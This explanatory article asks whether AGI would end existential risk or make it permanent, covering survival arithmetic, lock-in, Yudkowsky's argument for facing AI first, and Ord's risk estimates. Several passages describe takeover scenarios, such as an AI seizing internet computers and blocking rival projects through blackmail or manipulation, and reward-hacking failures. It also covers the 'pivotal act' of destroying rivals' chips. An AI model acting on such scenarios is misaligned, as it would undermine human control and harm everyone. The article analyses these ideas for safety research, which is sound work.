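# Would artificial general intelligence permanently change existential risk?

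## What would it mean for AGI to end existential risk, or to make it permanent?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and extreme climate change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well and as cheaply as people. It is usually listed alongside these threats, but unlike them, it might also eliminate some of the others. Since Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, some writers have held that AGI, if it goes well, would remove most other threats and make a lasting, safe civilisation possible. Others expect it to make a bad state of the world permanent, or to add dangers that never go away.

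In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Because dystopia counts, a world could face no danger of extinction and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

Philosophers have not settled the exact definition of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidates, which include a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. One can occur without the other. Suppose a world government maintains a cruel social order that it could abandon tomorrow but almost certainly never will. Humanity's potential is in one sense intact, because a better future remains possible, but the expected value of the future has collapsed.

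### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

AI companies, researchers and journalists use "AGI" in several senses. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to the news site Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026). A 2014 survey of experts, cited in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) sets a higher bar, requiring AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The arguments about permanence need something close to that, because they depend on AI taking over every job that keeps an institution running, including those of soldiers and judges.

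Recent announcements use "AGI" more loosely. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on "about this time" as when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, on a definition that leaves out physical work and most jobs. Infobae suggests that much of this disagreement is about words. Some speakers mean AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision,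 while others mean AI that people could trust to work unsupervised, which an institution meant to guard against catastrophe for centuries would need.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation across nearly all tasks. A system that could do a decade of the whole pharmaceutical industry's research in a week, and do equally well at diplomacy and engineering, would qualify. A US executive order of September 2026 uses the term much more broadly, directing federal agencies to say "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher Will MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, as a very rapid increase in AI capabilities with technological change following soon after. In the usual picture, AI systems do the research that produces better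 AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If a company trains a system to reduce accidents in a factory and the system learns to hide accident reports instead, it is misaligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote that humanity had no solution to this problem yet, though they suspected that enough time and effort would produce one. An aligned system can still pursue bad goals, as AI police would if they faithfully served a dictator.

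### Security, lock-in and singletons

Optimists hope for what Ord calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security* quotes him as saying that humanity has to get out of immediate danger and build safeguards against later dangers, including ones that nobody has foreseen. Stopping one engineered pandemic would deal only with the immediate danger, but detection and vaccine production good enough to stop every later outbreak would bring the world some way towards security, for as long as it kept those systems running.

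Lock-in is harder to define, and the literature contains two definitions that classify important cases differently. Ord says that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", so his definition depends on what anyone is able to do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future locks in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently infeasible.

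The cruel world government again shows the difference. Its rulers could change course, so on a plain reading of Ord's definition nothing has locked in, but an informed observer would predict cruelty for as long as the government lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's wording because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which becomes awkward once the relevant beings include AI systems built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill agrees with them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He counts rulers who could alter society but never will among the central cases that "lock-in" should cover.

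Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to persuasion. MacAskill adds that the definition does not specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence. The definition also applies to good outcomes, so existential security would itself be a lock-in, since whether humanity survives would have gone from an open question to a nearly settled one.

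A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Singletons and lock-in often appear together in this literature, but neither implies the other. A singleton might choose to dissolve itself, and scattered space colonies could lock in a divided future with no singleton.

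### The arithmetic of survival

Let r₁ be the chance of existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ the chance in the second century given survival through the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is the product

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If the risk is the same r every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small r is. Catastrophe is therefore nearly certain eventually, and a lower r only makes it likely to come later.

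Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He did not claim that the risk would stay at this level, but if it did, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The simplest model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) implies that, at a constant risk r per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. This is five when r is 1 in 6.

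For an even chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, humanity would need to face a risk of only about 0.007% per century, or 1 in 14,000. That is some 2,400 times lower than 1 in 6, and lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century from natural risks alone. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that he bases his reasoning on the roughly 2,000 centuries humanity has already survived. At a natural risk of 1% per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been roughly 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be well below 1%. If Ord's estimate were exact and constant, natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes would alone limit humanity's chance of reaching a million years to 37%.

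If the risk instead starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 and so on, which settles at about 70% however many centuries pass. Nearly all the danger comes early. The risks for all centuries add up to only one third, and the total chance of catastrophe can never exceed that sum. In Ord's own example, a risk that begins at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

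A falling risk leaves some chance of surviving indefinitely only if it falls fast enough for the sum of the risks over all centuries to be finite. If the risk per century is 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, and so on, it falls forever, but the chance of surviving n centuries is 5/(n + 5), which approaches zero as n grows.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving a million years |
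|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | 16% | practically none |
| 1%, constant | 90% | practically none |
| 0.007%, constant | 99.9% | about 50% |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8 … | 33% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% |

Humanity could be safe even with a risk that never falls, if the universe limits how long humanity can last and the risk is too small to add up to much in that time. *What is existential security* gives the example of a 1 in 100 trillion risk per year, which comes to about 1% over a trillion years. The "time of perils" debate is about whether real risk is likely to fall steeply. It is named for the hypothesis that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

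### Four ways it could go after AGI

AGI enters this arithmetic in two places. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays in some condition, such as exposure to asteroids, from step risks, which come with the passage to a new condition. It gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The arrival of AGI therefore contributes one factor to the product, while any risk that remains afterwards contributes a factor every century. To use invented numbers, if the transition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the remaining risk is 0.001% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 81%. If the remaining risk is 1% per century, the chance is practically zero, even if the transition itself carried no risk.

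The transition to AGI could have four broad outcomes. It may end in catastrophe, for example because misaligned systems take control or because rival states go to war over who will control AGI. Humanity may instead reach a good state that is lastingly safe, where the remaining risk is tiny or falls quickly. It may end up in a bad state that is also stable, such as a dictatorship whose AI police never defect and whose leader never dies. Or AGI may arrive without disaster but leave existential risk in place, in a divided world where each new generation of weapons or AI systems brings another chance of catastrophe.

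When optimists say AGI could end existential risk, they mean it could make the world lastingly safe and good. An eternal dictatorship might also end the risk of extinction, but its stability is what would make it an existential catastrophe. A low risk per century is therefore poor evidence of success unless we also know what kind of world has been made safe. When critics warn that AGI could make the problem permanent, some mean that the world could get stuck in a bad state like this dictatorship, and others mean that the danger could continue forever.

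Continuing danger is also unlikely to last forever, because if the risk does not fall, the product formula implies eventual catastrophe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that if a society has some fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, it should expect to end up in one eventually. That state could be good or bad.

### What the optimistic claim requires

The claim that AGI would permanently lower existential risk joins four claims together:

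1. Advanced AI can lower the other risks.
2. Those who control it will use it to do so.
3. The effect lasts.
4. What lasts is worth having.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. AI might speed up the design of pathogens more than the design of vaccines, so that even careful use could not lower the risk. It might be able to protect everyone, but governments might use it for an arms race instead. Good defences might work for two centuries and then decay, or the institutions that run them might slowly change their aims. A world authority might permanently end war and disease but forbid anyone to question it. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 41%, before subtracting anything for the risk of the transition itself.

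Evidence for one of the four is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extremely durable institutions feasible, which bears on whether an effect could last. They say that they mostly defend feasibility and only briefly discuss whether people would want to build such institutions. They also warn that a stable institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could itself be an existential risk.

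The value of the result is also a matter of degree. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises an argument by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who reject the assumption that most futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If they are right, a civilisation could be safe and decent to live in for a million years, yet have settled early on values or a division of power that prevented much of what it might have achieved. The survival formula does not measure that loss.

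## Why did Yudkowsky argue that solving AI first would help with every other danger?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI "could be the powerful solution to other existential risks", and he worried that people who underestimate intelligence would overlook their best hope of survival. Most of the chapter, however, is about how AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky drafted it in 2006 while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

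### The ordering argument

Yudkowsky expected that people would have to face smarter-than-human intelligence sooner or later, because he found it implausible that humanity could last for thousands or millions of years without anyone creating it. He argued that if people handle that challenge successfully, they can call on smarter-than-human help with every later one.

He then compared AI with molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines, some able to copy themselves, to build things atom by atom. Nanotechnologists hoped to develop defensive shields before offensive weapons, but Yudkowsky doubted they could, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. People had guns centuries before bulletproof vests, used smallpox as a weapon before they had a vaccine, and still have no shield against a nuclear explosion. A "Friendly AI", his term for an AI designed with motives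 that reliably benefit humanity, could help with this problem. Nanotechnology would not help with AI in the same way, and would probably make it more dangerous by supplying so much computing power that a team could build AI by brute force, without understanding it.

Yudkowsky argues that if people survive nanotechnology first, they still have to face AI, but if they succeed with AI first, they will have a very capable AI to help them face nanotechnology. He generalises that, other things being equal, humanity should confront AI before any technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder.

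Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if humanity faces it without AI, AI has a 30% chance, and a successful AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If AI comes first, it is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%. The risk from AI is 30% in either order, but developing AI first reduces the risk from nanotechnology.

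The argument depends heavily on "other things being equal". If developing nanotechnology first gave researchers time to reduce AI's risk to 10%, that order would be better, with a 72% chance of survival. With these numbers, the two orders are equally safe if waiting lowers AI's risk to about 14%. Yudkowsky thought delay would mostly increase the risk, because cheaper computing lets people with less understanding build AI and does nothing to make that AI Friendly. Yet he also wrote that laying the foundations of Friendly AI would take years or decades, which is a reason to want AI later.

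### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

The chapter also classifies strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A local strategy requires only talent, will and money concentrated in one place. A majoritarian strategy requires the cooperation of most members of a large existing group, such as a parliament, an electorate or the states in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy requires everyone's cooperation, because a lone defector or a small group can ruin it.

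Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noticed that people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, with decades of effort and some luck. Local ones are usually the most realistic, since raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing world politics. A local effort can speed up a good technology, but stopping a bad one tends to require unanimity. This is partly why he sought safety in building the right AI rather than in preventing the wrong one.

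Yudkowsky thinks the kind of strategy that could work for AI depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. He considers four possibilities.

| What AI turns out to be like | What would keep humanity safe |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unFriendly minority | Majoritarian: most developers build Friendly AI, perhaps under laws that penalise those whose AIs do harm |
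| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a single Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Easy local: one project succeeds |
| The first AI past some threshold could wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, or protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly | Hard local: the first project past the threshold succeeds at its first attempt |
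| One AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of every Friendly AI, and no AI can stop researchers from building more | Unanimous: every developer succeeds every time |

The hard local case is what Yudkowsky calls a first-mover effect. The outcome for life that began on Earth then depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses a key threshold of intelligence. He gives three examples, each with a different threshold:

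- An AI becomes able to sustain its own improvement and reaches superintelligence within weeks, before any rival gets that far.
- Two AIs are almost level, but the leader solves protein folding three days early, invents nanotechnology six hours early, and uses its fast new machines to shut down the other's research.
- The first AI to absorb the computers on the internet keeps them from everyone else, then blocks rival projects through economic power, blackmail or manipulation.

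His precedent is the human species. Chimpanzees were only slightly behind in evolutionary terms, and humans ended up with all the technology.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity is doomed in the unanimous case. He compares it to dealing cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. If each new AI had an independent 1 in 52 chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 14%.

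He makes the same objection to "capped" AIs, which choose never to increase their abilities beyond a fixed point. They make no difference unless they can defeat uncapped AIs or prevent people from building them. Otherwise, people will keep building new AIs until one is a superintelligence, which may be friendly or unfriendly. A first-mover effect would end this process with the first superintelligence. In the survival formula, it would replace a risk that returns with every new AI with a single risk at the transition.

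Yudkowsky planned to prepare for the hard local case, and to switch to making most AIs Friendly if no sudden jump in intelligence came. He thought the opposite plan was much more dangerous. An AI built to stay Friendly under harsh conditions would probably stay Friendly under mild ones, but an AI built only for mild conditions might fail under harsh ones, just as a bridge built for cars may collapse under a truck.

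### Why not make people smarter instead?

Some people would rather meet the challenge with smarter humans than with machines. Yudkowsky considers an extreme version, in which scientists scan a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then gradually upgrade it. He argues that this could hardly happen before AI. Simulating a brain in enough detail takes more computing power than the brain has. By the time scanners were good enough, researchers would already have years of detailed pictures of neural circuits at work. Upgrading the scan without driving it insane would also take a deep understanding of how it works, because evolution did not design the brain for modification. Anyone with this computing power and knowledge could build AI more easily. He compares building AI to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, which is hard but easier than gradually enlarging a living bird, without hurting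 it, until it is as big and fast as a 747.

Yudkowsky thought mild enhancement of human intelligence would achieve too little. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 adds no ability that humanity could not get by employing someone already gifted. Going well beyond any existing genius would create a new danger, since an unbalanced augmented human might build a self-improving AI. He granted that a kind person already has all the moral complexity that the makers of a Friendly AI would have to build in. But he expected biology to be slow and regulators to refuse human experiments, and a plan that relies on enhancement fails if AI arrives first. He was not very confident in this view, and wrote that he might change jobs if a safer and sufficiently powerful route turned up.

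He was right about the sequence. AI systems that speed up research exist in 2026, while nobody has scanned and upgraded a human mind.

### From being able to help to helping

Yudkowsky himself named the most obvious way the ordering argument could go wrong, which is to assume that a superintelligence would do something just because it could. He calls this the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. One of his other examples is the step from "AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives" to "we should build AI".

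The ordering argument avoids the fallacy by definition, because it is only about Friendly AI. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in making the AI Friendly. The attempt can fail technically, when the AI does not work as its makers expected, or philosophically, when they have tried to build the wrong thing. Alignment would prevent only the technical kind of failure. To illustrate the philosophical kind, Yudkowsky imagines developers who program an AI to implement communism, or any other favourite political system, sincerely believing it will make people happy. Such an AI might protect humanity from nanotechnology very well and still leave people worse off, because its makers gave it no way to reconsider the political system if their belief proved false.

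Yudkowsky's example of technical failure criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who replied to it. Hibbard had proposed that developers train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result as the emotional values of more complex machines. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to recognise smiles might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. During development, the machine would seem to work because it could earn its reward only by pleasing people. As a superintelligence, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

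In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one type of neural network. Even that type, he wrote, can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces. He also thought it contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to make that distinction.

Hibbard is right that a developer who thinks of smiley faces can include them in the network's training data as wrong answers, but this fixes only a mistake that somebody foresaw. The contradiction goes away once we separate what an AI knows from what it values. A superintelligence could understand that its makers meant human happiness and still pursue whatever they had actually hard-wired.

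By 2004 Hibbard had replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This would help as long as people can spot the errors and the machine cannot manufacture the agreement. Yudkowsky similarly worried that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewrite their brains until they were satisfied.

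If Hibbard were right that good motives are fairly easy to build into AI, the case for facing AI first would be stronger, because doing so would be less dangerous.

### A sudden leap or gradual progress?

Yudkowsky expected a first-mover effect mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite steadily. While each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, any reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process stops. At 1.0006, the process can continue without limit,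 so steady work by developers could result in a sudden jump in the AI's abilities.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He expected progress to come from many small innovations, spread across many teams that learn and buy from one another. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated again in June 2011, at an event held by the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, wrote that one team was unlikely to find a design innovation powerful enough to take its AI "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". The audience favoured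 Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side the second time, so the debate mainly left more of them unsure.

The historical precedents are mixed. As one reader pointed out under Hanson's post, the first creatures with human-level intelligence came to dominate all others, but the first farmers did not come to dominate all other humans. Another reader replied that Hanson's arguments do not cover governments, which have far more resources than a small team and can keep secrets better. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and a four-year lead would be very long if AI were driving its own progress.

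Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It also concluded, with little confidence, that no significant bottlenecks would stop further progress over the next twelve months.

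AI is therefore speeding up AI research, as Yudkowsky predicted, but not yet in a self-sustaining reaction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still control the work and use the models largely as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Two years of progress in one is also much slower than a leap within weeks. And METR did not measure how many further improvements each improvement would cause without human help, which is the number Yudkowsky's analogy depends on.

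Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. If so, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that rivals could use, which fits Hanson's picture of progress that spreads.

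The leading companies' advantage looks short-lived. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Neither comparison shows how far ahead the companies' unreleased models are, so the true lead is probably longer than three months. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has barely changed, and that ruling this out requires looking at the internal ones.

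A first-mover effect is possible even with a short lead if there is a threshold at which that lead becomes decisive. In Yudkowsky's example, six hours were enough. Quick imitation therefore does not refute his argument, but it means a first mover would have only months to turn its lead into lasting control. METR's published findings do not show that such a threshold exists.

Facing AI before nanotechnology could still be preferable even if AI improves gradually, because a series of improving systems could also help with other dangers. But gradual progress removes the hope of settling the matter with one success. Each new generation of AI from every serious developer would have to turn out well enough, and helpful systems would have to stay ahead of harmful ones. Yudkowsky thought this majoritarian case would take laws and shared standards as well as good engineering.

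### From building Friendly AI to calling for a halt

Yudkowsky kept to the plan of building a safe AI first for some years, and later gave it a narrower goal, which he called a "pivotal act". In a pivotal act, the first group with a sufficiently aligned AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His stock example, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He was illustrating how drastic the act would have to be, not proposing a plan. In terms of the card deck, the first AI would only need to stop the dealing instead of solving every problem. In the same list, he guessed that within two years of one group gaining the ability to destroy the world with AI, five others would have it too.

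By then Yudkowsky had nearly given up on the research succeeding in time. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their thesis: the companies now trying to build AI smarter than people at everything will end life on Earth if they succeed. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of the book repeats the story that Yudkowsky and others told between 2005 and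 2008. He still believes that a superintelligence will not acquire good motives by default, that a single one could kill everyone, and that its makers get only one try. He no longer hopes that a small, careful group will get it right first.

Yudkowsky could have changed his mind even if the ordering argument was right. Suppose that the risk from AI in the earlier example is 95% instead of 30%. Developing AI first still gives a slightly better chance of surviving both technologies than developing nanotechnology first, 4.9% against 4%, but both chances are terrible. If a long halt could bring AI's risk down to 50%, the chance of surviving both would rise to 40%, even if humanity had to face nanotechnology without AI's help in the meantime. He has also reversed his view of human enhancement, and now argues for making people smarter while AI development is halted.

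Some people who share Yudkowsky's concerns do not accept a number near 95%. A commenter on LessWrong, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, finds the book's case plausible without a radical discontinuity but cannot see how it could be certain without one. The commenter argues that AI will keep improving until superintelligence arrives, so the people who build it will live in a different world from ours and may have better ways to align it. Yudkowsky's forecasting record is another reason for caution. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Powerful AI has come before molecular nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2006, but without the solution to Friendliness that was supposed to make that order better.

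A halt is also the kind of plan Yudkowsky used to dismiss, since relinquishing a technology tends to require everyone's agreement. In 2006 he could imagine governments regulating a small number of very expensive supercomputers, but he would not rely on it, because laptops eventually match the power of earlier supercomputers. The most advanced models now depend on huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. This makes a halt more like nuclear arms control, where agreement among the states that own the facilities may be enough. Open-weight models and more efficient training methods would weaken such an agreement each year, so governments would have to keep tightening it. A halt would also delay the help Yudkowsky once expected from Friendly AI, and until then humanity would have to rely on its other defences against pandemics and nuclear war.

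## How could advanced AI reduce the other existential risks?

How much a successful AI could lower existential risk depends on the size and sources of the other dangers. Ord's book gives the best-known breakdown, with rough odds that each source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord explained which way four of these risks had moved but gave no new numbers.

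| Source of risk | Ord's estimate (2020) | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | |
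| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

Excluding unaligned AI, these estimates combine to a background risk of about 9%. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the "other" category make up roughly 96% of that. If AI eliminated the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and climate change, the total would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. On Ord's numbers, then, how much AI could reduce the background risk depends mostly on how well it protects against engineered pandemics and technologies that nobody has invented yet.

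These estimates are uncertain. Ord wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA, in the EA Forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, calls even that range surprisingly precise for such a topic. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, notes that critics find the odds for engineered pandemics and climate change too high. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, raises a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse. When people rank threats by uncertain estimates, the threats at the top tend to be those whose estimates happened to err upwards. If the pandemic estimate is inflated, AI has less risk to reduce. But unaligned AI has the highest estimate of all, so the same correction would also lower the estimated risk of building it.

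Ord also assumes that humanity will take serious steps to protect itself, and he would roughly double his total under business as usual. His numbers may therefore already include some of the help people expect from AI.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Astronomers have done much of the work on asteroids without advanced AI. They have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. AI could search telescope images for the remaining objects and help engineers design spacecraft to deflect one, but somebody would still have to build the spacecraft in time.

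Supervolcanoes are a harder problem because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Toba erupted 74,000 years ago, and estimates of how often eruptions that large occur range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million, or between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) thinks AI might predict such eruptions or reduce their effects, but may be unable to prevent them.

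Protection would therefore mean surviving the aftermath, when ash and sulphate dim the sun and harvests fail. AI could help by developing foods that grow without sunlight and planning how to distribute food stocks when trade breaks down. The same preparations would help after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact.

### Engineered pandemics

Early detection could stop an outbreak while it is small. Ord is hopeful about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms. Laboratories could run it on wastewater or on air from airports. A new pathogen would show up as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes exponentially more common, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. AI could find that sequence in an enormous amount of harmless material. It could also check orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies do not unknowingly make parts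 of a dangerous virus. Both uses appear in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

Physical protection works even against a pathogen that nobody has identified. Ord was struck by how little Covid spread on aeroplanes, largely because of their air filters. Offices and schools could install similar filters, or lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs and may do little harm to skin and eyes. AI might make this equipment better and cheaper, but the basic technology already exists.

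AI could speed up some parts of vaccine development much more than others. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, widely known as the fastest developed before Covid, took about four years, and most took far longer. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. AI has already advanced part of the underlying science. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted those of 200 million. But a vaccine also needs human trials, factories and official approval. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that AI will speed up computational biology much more than drug development, where experiments are slow. Regulators can also cause delays. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce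 such meetings 15 days ahead.

Some pathogens could get past all these defences. If nobody was sequencing samples in the right places, a disease with a long incubation period might infect most of humanity before anyone fell ill. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. They feared that such bacteria would evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Clean air in offices would not protect crops, so preventing anyone from making these organisms may be the only adequate defence. That could require more monitoring of laboratories than governments or the public would accept.

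### Nuclear war

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, partly because he knew of no established way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from a peak of more than 70,000. One team of climate scientists estimated that after a war between Russia and the United States, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve over 5 billion people. Another team predicted much less soot and a milder outcome. Either way, the survivors would struggle to deal with the next threat.

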